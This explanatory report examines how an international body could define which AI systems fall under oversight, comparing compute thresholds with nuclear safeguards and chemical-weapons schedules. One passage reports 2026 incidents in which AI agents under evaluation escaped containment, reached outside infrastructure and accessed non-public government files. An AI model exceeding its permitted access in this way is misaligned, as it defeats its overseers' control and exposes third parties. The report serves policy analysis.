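# Criteria for deciding which AI systems fall under international oversight

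## What scope criteria are and why international AI oversight needs them

A scope criterion is a written test for whether an AI system, an activity or an organisation falls under the oversight of an outside body. Oversight here means duties owed to that body, such as declaring a project, reporting on it, admitting inspectors or getting approval before going ahead. National AI laws already contain such tests. An international body would need them too, because states give international bodies limited powers and watch those limits closely. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to examine an AI developer's systems, so much of what follows concerns proposals and comparisons with other fields.

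On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

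A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided, at which duties begin. The Call does not set such a level or specify which abilities would count or who would test for them. Governments would have to negotiate these details, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Call is not binding and creates no agency.

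The office of the President of the Republic of Finland counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories included Finland's president and prime minister, Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, and leaders or ministers from Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

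The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reported that nine more countries joined soon afterwards, with the United States and China still absent in late October. On 28 October, Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), citing the Norwegian government, reported that leaders from 31 countries took part, a figure that counts participants, not signatories. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

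A second declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. It committed its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Such a framework could provide a way to measure models, but states would still have to choose the threshold at which duties begin. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December. Before that meeting, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* described the question of who would have the power to enforce any rules as still unsettled.

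### Powers that states confer

An international body has only the powers that states give it, whether they create it by treaty or through an organisation they already belong to. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1996, when it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The organisation's members had given it public health tasks, including dealing with the health effects of such weapons, but not the task of ruling on their legality. The Court does accept that a body can have unwritten powers if it could not do its work without them. A loosely worded mandate therefore leaves room to argue either that a body has a particular power or that it does not.

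Ordinary treaties bind only the states that join them. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures on every UN member when it finds a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN's two existing AI bodies, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, have no comparable authority. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement between countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

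Most frontier developers are companies, and treaties usually place duties on states. If a treaty requires notice of a large AI project, the member state takes on that duty and must use its own law to make the company comply. The treaty cannot bind the company in this way if its home state has not joined. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, favoured holding a laboratory accountable if an AI agent built on its model hacked a Barbadian bank. A treaty would help her government do that only if the laboratory's home state had accepted the duty too.

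The Paris Call differed in that companies signed it directly. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed it along with Canada, France and four other countries. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. It remained unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

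Scope criteria define what oversight a government consents to when it joins a treaty. Before joining, it will want to know which of its laboratories, data centres and perhaps military projects outsiders could examine. If the criteria are vague, it cannot tell, and the oversight body cannot easily show that it is acting within its powers. Vague criteria also allow scope creep, in which a body's oversight grows beyond the purpose or the cases that its members agreed to.

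Governments need some agreement on what makes AI dangerous before they can agree on scope criteria, and there is not much yet. A state worried mainly about AI-assisted bioweapons would test for different things than a state worried about disinformation. Governments differ sharply over the dangers, particularly between richer and poorer countries, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, whom Goldberg interviewed, described a common criticism that the UN cannot address an issue until its members have enough consensus on it.

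Some critics do not want to wait for an international agreement. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing European legislation and anti-hacking laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He has a point about speed, because national law applies to companies without a treaty. But this approach depends on the will of the few governments with leading developers on their territory, and it gives everyone else no right to check those developers.

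### The four parts of a criterion

Any scope criterion has to settle which unit it covers, which property of that unit someone measures, what evidence of the measurement the body accepts, and what consequence follows. An invented rule contains all four:

*A member state must notify the body before a developer on its territory starts a training run that will use more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's signed record of chips and planned running time counts as proof.*

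Training turns a program with random settings into a working model. Computers feed the program large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A training run is this process carried out once, from start to finish. FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of these steps is the model's training compute. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) The rule's threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run that exceeds it triggers the duty to notify.

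Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. A 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the state does not have to give notice. If the developer plans 150 days instead, the run uses about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the state has to notify.

**The unit** in this example is a training run. Drafters could instead choose a finished model, a cluster of chips, a developer or a whole state, and the choice changes what is covered. A developer might stay below a per-run threshold by splitting the 150 days into two runs, but a per-model threshold would count them together. Even the model can be too narrow a unit. After a series of security incidents in 2026, Biometric Update observed that an autonomous system's risk also depends on its credentials, tools and network access. Two copies of the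 same model pose different risks if only one has internet access.

The property measured is training compute, which is not dangerous in itself but stands in for abilities that are harder to measure. The drafters could instead measure those abilities directly, or use the developer's size or an event such as a serious incident. The Call uses the word "capability", which covers many properties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists nine capabilities associated with loss of human control, taken from the International AI Safety Report. They include scheming, persuasion, self-replication, offensive hacking and the ability to develop further AI. Each would need its own test and threshold. A criterion can also combine two properties. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes confidential notification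 to a regulator where serious cyber capability coincides with foreseeable exposure to attack.

**The evidence** in the example is a signed record from the developer. The figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumes a certain chip efficiency. If the developer claims 3.5 × 10¹⁴ instead, the 150-day run comes to roughly 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drops below the threshold, although the project is unchanged. The body might therefore ask for measurements from the data centre or send inspectors. Capabilities are harder to verify, because results vary with the test and the tester's effort. Two company heads raised this problem at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting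 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

**The consequence** is a notice, which is about the lightest duty available. Heavier ones include regular reports, inspections and a ban on proceeding without approval. The weight of the consequence affects the bargaining over everything else. A government may accept a rough measure if crossing the line only means filing a form, but dispute the exact threshold if it means foreign inspectors. The Call specifies a consequence (a meeting of states) and gives a rough idea of the unit (frontier models). It describes the property only as "capability" and does not specify the evidence.

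### Covering too much and too little

No measurable property matches a danger exactly, so every criterion misclassifies some cases. Over-inclusion means covering cases that do not pose the targeted risk. If the 150-day run in the example produces a harmless model that only forecasts the weather, the state still has to notify the body. Under-inclusion means missing cases that do pose the risk. The 100-day run might produce a model that excels at breaking into computer systems, and the state would not have to notify the body.

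Even a sensible-looking criterion, such as one tied to a product's release, would have applied too late to cover several incidents in 2026. Biometric Update noted that they all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached third parties after a configuration error gave them internet access.

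Drafters have a tool for each kind of error. A presumption treats a case as covered unless the party concerned shows otherwise, so the developer of the weather model could win an exemption by showing that the model should not be covered. A designation is a body's formal decision that a named system or organisation is covered, so the body could include the hacking model even though it fell below the threshold. The EU's AI Act contains both tools. Both have drawbacks, because somebody has to judge the developers' arguments, and a power to designate gives the body discretion that cautious states may not want to grant.

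### Fixed numbers and open standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which settle in advance what counts, from standards, which leave part of that judgement to whoever applies them. The 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is a rule. A developer can calculate whether a planned system will reach it before buying any chips, and an inspector with the same records will get the same answer. This appeals to states that distrust one another, which is why several treaty proposals rely on numerical thresholds.

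Numerical thresholds become outdated. Developers learn to get the same ability out of fewer operations, so dangerous models begin to fall below the threshold. Chips also get faster and cheaper, so ordinary projects begin to exceed it. Under-inclusion and over-inclusion can therefore both grow under an unchanged rule, and amending a treaty is slow.

The definition of frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is closer to a standard. As quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it covers highly capable general-purpose models, as well as some narrow systems with harmful capabilities, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Nobody has to update this definition, because the comparison shifts as new models appear. But parties can disagree in good faith about whether a given model matches the best,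 since it may lead in mathematics and trail in programming. The definition also stops covering models as newer ones overtake them, even though a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, when it is no longer near the frontier.

The ministers who met at the Seoul summit in May 2024 chose more open-ended criteria. Their criteria for assessing risk "may include" a model's capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, foreseeable misuse, the setting in which people deploy it, its reach and "other relevant risk factors", as Computer Weekly quoted them in *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. This list seems to cover almost any danger, but the ministers assigned no weights, so it is hard to say which models fall under it. A government that wanted to shield its own developer could point to a model's strong safeguards, and a rival government could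 point to the model's reach. Whoever settles that dispute in effect decides the scope, so a state that consents to such a standard also consents to someone's later judgement about which models it covers. If the standard set a numerical threshold instead, states would have most of that argument before signing.

The Seoul ministers wanted to move from the open list towards something firmer. Their examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks included meaningful help to non-state actors in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also included the ability to evade human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. The 27 states and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, Freshfields reported. The states included the United States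 but not China. When the Call came in September 2026, more than two years after Seoul, the thresholds had still not been set. The United States did not sign the Call.

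## Lists and quantities in nuclear and chemical weapons law

Negotiators have previously agreed on fixed lists and numbers for materials that have both weapons and ordinary uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays out of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for its members, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits chemical plants. Neither agency could inspect every mine, hospital and paint factory, so the drafters had to decide where oversight would stop.

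### Where nuclear safeguards begin and end

Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to check on nuclear material. Each state signs its own agreement with the agency, and most agreements follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. Source material is mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Enriched uranium contains more than the natural share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That share, called the enrichment, is about 0.7% in natural uranium, usually 3 to 5% in power-station fuel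 and around 90% in weapons.

This criterion is based on the material itself, so inspectors visit a factory because it contains uranium or plutonium. The rest of the model agreement narrows the undertaking by exempting mining and ore processing from full safeguards. These begin when the material reaches a "composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication or for being isotopically enriched" and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They typically start at the conversion plant, which purifies the concentrate that a mill makes from mined ore. Before that point, the state only has to tell the agency about imports of the material and exports to states without nuclear weapons, unless the trade is for specifically non-nuclear purposes. (A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, also requires information about the mines, as the IAEA explains in its safeguards glossary.) The drafters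 exempted the early stages because they wanted inspectors to concentrate on those where someone could readily make a weapon from the material.

The agency can also end safeguards on material once it determines that the material has been used up, diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or become practically impossible to recover. If a state wants to use uranium in alloys or ceramics, it agrees with the agency on the conditions for ending safeguards. When a state sends material abroad, safeguards on it in that state end once the receiving state has taken responsibility for it.

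The undertaking covers only peaceful activities, and the NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. A state without nuclear weapons may therefore take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. It must first tell the agency that it will not use the material for explosives and that the project breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully. The state and the agency then set out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it. Some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so inspectors could lose access to material well suited to a bomb.

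### Small amounts and significant quantities

A state can ask the agency to exempt small holdings, such as gram quantities in measuring instruments and plutonium that consists mostly of plutonium-238. It can also ask to exempt up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium and one kilogram of special fissionable material. Plutonium counts toward the kilogram at its full weight, uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium below 20% counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A state could therefore exempt one kilogram of plutonium, 5 kilograms of uranium at 20% or 80 kilograms at 5%. Safeguards have to apply again if the state later wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material.

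A second weighted unit, the effective kilogram, determines how much inspection a plant can receive. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Two tonnes of reactor fuel at 5% and about 6.2 kilograms of uranium at 90% both come to five effective kilograms. A plant that holds or handles no more than five effective kilograms a year gets at most one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, a plant working with plutonium or with uranium enriched beyond 5% has a yearly ceiling of 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is its effective kilograms, or 450 inspector-days, whichever is greater. At 400 effective kilograms the ceiling is 600 days, and four times as much material only doubles it. These limits also protect the state, because it knows before it signs how much inspection it might have to accept.

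The stated aim of safeguards is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in time, but the model agreement gives no figure, and the IAEA supplied one later. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during processing. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment. Moore warns against reading these values as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

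A significant quantity helps determine how often inspectors visit, but not whether safeguards apply, because states must also account for much smaller amounts. Moore estimates that if the IAEA lowered the plutonium figure from 8 kilograms to 4, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, and what its members are willing to pay for helps keep the figure at 8 kilograms. Moore describes any change as politically charged, but he accepts that there is arguably a hole in the system if somebody can build a weapon with less than the official amount.

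In the 1970s the IAEA began to offer states with little or no nuclear material a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed procedures, including regular reports and routine inspections, as long as the state stayed below the exemption limits and had no material in a nuclear facility. The agency thus gave up the reports and inspections it needed to check whether a state still qualified. Its Board of Governors revised the standard text on 20 September 2005. States that have a facility or plan one no longer qualify, and the others have to submit an initial inventory and accept inspections. But the revised text binds only the states that have accepted it. On 30 June 2020, 63 states operated under the revised text and 31 still had the old one, according to 核物質管理センター (2022), Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center.

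### Three schedules of chemicals

Thousands of chemicals are poisonous, and industry makes many of them in bulk, so the CWC could not rely on a handful of elements. It has three lists, called schedules, that identify the chemicals states must declare and inspectors may check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for placing a chemical on each list.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been used as weapons or pose a high risk of such use, and that have little or no peaceful use. A chemical may pose a high risk because its structure resembles that of a listed agent, because it is lethal and has other properties that suit a weapon, or because it is used in the last step of making an agent. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives nerve and blister agents as examples of Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, either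 as possible weapons or as important ingredients for making them, and that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been or might be used as weapons, or that help to produce chemicals on the other two schedules, but that industry may make in large quantities. Phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, is on Schedule 3.

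States only have to take the Chemical Weapons Convention's criteria into account when they list chemicals, so drawing up the lists takes judgement. Applying the lists follows a fixed rule, so a plant manager can simply look up a chemical by its registry number.

Schedule 1 has the strictest limits. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* allows a state to hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place in a single small facility, under inspection and with monitoring instruments on site. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything. The requirement to give 30 days' notice before transferring any Schedule 1 chemical was too broad, because the list includes saxitoxin,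 a shellfish poison used in medical diagnosis. An added paragraph now lets a state give notice at the time of transfer if it sends 5 milligrams or less for diagnostic use.

For the other categories, the convention sets one threshold for declaration and usually a higher one for routine inspection. The Schedule 2 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, and the Schedule 3 figures come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*. The rules for unlisted chemicals are in the same site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*.

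| Chemical | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

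Part A of Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and part B lists their ingredients. The asterisk marks BZ, an incapacitating agent. The figures cover plants that produce, process or consume a Schedule 2 chemical. They apply to any of the previous three years or to plans for the next, so one year of low activity does not exempt a plant from inspection.

### A plant that makes 150 tonnes

Suppose a plant makes 150 tonnes of phosgene a year, and its site makes no other Schedule 3 chemical. The company's government has to declare the site to the OPCW because production exceeds the 30-tonne threshold. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) applies the same threshold to British sites. The government reports past production within 90 days of the end of the year and planned production at least 60 days before the next year starts. It has to give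 the owner, the location, the plant's main activities and the purpose of the phosgene, but it only has to give the amount as a range, here 30 to 200 tonnes.

The OPCW will not send a routine inspection team to a site that makes 150 tonnes of phosgene a year, because routine inspection begins above 200 tonnes for the site as a whole. India's National Authority CWC, which runs the convention's procedures in that country, likewise advises companies that a facility may have to file a declaration without being open to inspection. If a second plant on the 150-tonne site makes another 60 tonnes, the total rises to 210 tonnes and the site becomes eligible for routine inspection. It also becomes eligible if the company plans to make 220 tonnes next year.

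An eligible site may still never be inspected. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites at random, weighting the draw by geography and what it knows about each site. Each country also has a yearly limit on inspections, which covers Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals together. The limit is three inspections plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can get at most eight inspections, and a country with 1,000 can get at most 20. Inspectors give at least five days' notice and stay for no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit. They check the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

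Under these rules a plant can make 150 tonnes of phosgene, a former war gas, every year without a routine inspection, while a state may hold only one tonne of nerve agent. The drafters chose this under-inclusion because phosgene has too many commercial users to be treated like sarin. The plant must still be declared, so other governments know where it is. Another member state that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, however much the plant produces.

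### Chemicals on no list

A plant that makes pesticides or medicines may handle no scheduled chemical and still have equipment that could produce one. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) gives this versatility as the reason for covering sites that make unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", a category that includes most carbon compounds. The convention sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. It leaves out sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. The drafters used tonnage as a proxy for how quickly a plant could switch to making weapons, which they could not easily measure. They also delayed inspections of these sites until the fourth year of the convention, so that the OPCW could first report on its experience with the scheduled chemicals.

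Because no list could anticipate every poison, the ban on chemical weapons depends on purpose, under a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the OPCW, defines any toxic chemical or ingredient of one as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's schedules, and a waterworks may store as much as it needs to disinfect the supply, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army puts it into a shell to gas people.

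The criterion works as a presumption. The reference to types and quantities makes intent easier to judge from outside, because a government with several tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim to be doing medical research. The ban depends on purpose, so it also covers chemicals that the schedules do not list. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that states changed the schedules in 2019 for the first time since the convention took effect, but a new nerve agent made as a weapon before then was already illegal. The schedules add routine declarations and inspections, which an unlisted poison can escape for years.

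### How far the same features hold for AI

Inspectors can find, weigh and seal nuclear material. They add what arrives at a plant to the opening stock, subtract what leaves and compare the result with what is there, so a theft should show up as a shortfall. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief can copy it without removing anything. Terminating oversight is a problem for the same reason, since a developer can prove that it deleted one copy but can hardly prove that no others exist. The chips that train models are a better match for nuclear material because they take up space, draw power and can be in only one place at a time. But uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so its composition is itself a warning, while the chips in a data centre look the same to an inspector whether they are training a weather model or a hacking model.

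Both regimes use units that different parties can check and add up. The effective kilogram puts plutonium and several grades of uranium on one scale, and states accept it because the physics behind it is well understood. Training compute can also be added up, but nobody has a comparable formula for converting operations into danger. The plutonium figures used by the IAEA and the US Department of Energy still differ by a factor of two after eight decades of weapons research, yet inspections continue, which suggests that a perfect formula is not essential. States could also agree on an imperfect number for AI, provided they treat it as a negotiated figure that they will have to revisit.

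Governments would have to revisit a compute threshold for AI far more often than the lists and quantities in nuclear and chemical weapons law. The properties of plutonium do not change, and the chemical schedules went 22 years without an amendment, but a compute threshold could be out of date within a year or two. INFCIRC/153 offers one model for faster revision, since the IAEA's Board can raise the exemption limits for all states at once. Changes to the small quantities protocol are slower because each state has to accept them separately. If an AI treaty worked that way, about a third of the states concerned might still be applying the original threshold 15 years later. A treaty would need to let the oversight body or a committee of members adjust the threshold, and cautious governments would probably want limits on the size of any adjustment.

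The chemical schedules also depend on the fact that the most dangerous chemicals mostly have little commercial value. The strictest rules therefore cost industry little, and the rules get lighter as civilian use grows. The most capable AI models, by contrast, tend to be both the most concerning and the ones companies most want to sell. Such a model might belong on Schedule 1 for its potential for harm and on Schedule 3 for its commercial use. I expect this conflict to cause more trouble in a negotiation than any problem of measurement, because companies would fight strict limits on their main products.

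A purpose test would carry over to AI more easily for deliberate misuse. For example, a treaty could ban the use of any AI system to develop biological weapons, which would cover future systems without listing them. But quantity is much weaker evidence of intent for AI, because a single copy of a general-purpose model can help with both vaccines and weapons. A purpose test would also not cover accidents. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, which a treaty would be unlikely to prohibit. To cover such cases, drafters would need a criterion based on what a system can do or on the incident itself.

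Precise criteria also do little about states that have not accepted them. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But in the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, the safeguards covered only selected facilities under voluntary offers, and in India, Israel and Pakistan only specified items. Full safeguards apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The CWC sets the same tonnage thresholds for every member, including the United States, Russia and China, but all of them had agreed to give up chemical weapons. The United States and China have made no comparable promise about frontier AI.

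## Training compute and chip counts as criteria

Proposals for an AI treaty usually start with training compute because a developer can work it out before a training run begins. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they argue that no one can confidently predict this in advance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and by then somebody may already have stolen the model.

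A large training run also leaves physical traces, because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

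*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) adds that a well-placed threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers, because they cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

### Estimating a run in advance

A language model consists of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Developers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple approximation:

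C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To process one token, the computer carries out about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is:

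C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These dimensions are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A developer chooses both numbers at the planning stage, and an inspector can later compare the resulting compute with the hardware. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would need about 104 days to complete this run. If the data centre's records show that the same chips worked for 200 days, the developer needs to explain the difference.

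A treaty would have to specify which parameters count, because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger one. The smaller count is correct because it matches the work the chips do, and its result agrees with the estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues use. But if the treaty allowed it, a government that wanted to embarrass a rival could use the larger count.

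A chip's speed also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 can complete 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts either the operations performed or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their count by using less precise numbers.

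### Four proposals and their limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by treaty and found that four set numerical limits. The four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table shows what each would prohibit and what it would allow with a licence or monitoring. Some of the limits apply to computing speed, in FLOP/s, or to the size of a chip cluster.

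| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed or cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
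| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The model in the worked example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be illegal under two of the treaties. Its training compute is 36 times Scher and colleagues' prohibition limit and 3.6 times Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit. That compute is less than 4% of what Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would allow, so the model would be lawful under both of those proposals if its developer had a licence.

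Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would need, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They wanted it below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous systems, with a margin in case those methods improve. When they wrote, several models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships were so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships.

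The stricter figure of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it could stop people from making large changes to them. The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

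Al Ramiah and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from long records of known failures. AI has no such record, and tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find a danger that nobody has thought to test for, so they use compute as a measurable substitute. They considered adding the speed of memory and of the connections between chips, but decided that these were too complicated for a clear trigger. They describe 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and the EU's AI Act uses the same figure. In a separate paper, Barten and Koopmanschap, who also worked on the first, list it as a prohibition limit. Crossing that threshold under EU law brings extra duties rather than a ban, so their proposal attaches a much heavier consequence to a borrowed number.

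In 2023, Miotti and Wasil recommended a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in *Taking control*, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT, a system that politicians had heard of. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and other colleagues published about 18 months later, allows 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times more. It also limits computing speed. The two limits reinforce each other, because a developer working at a steady 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

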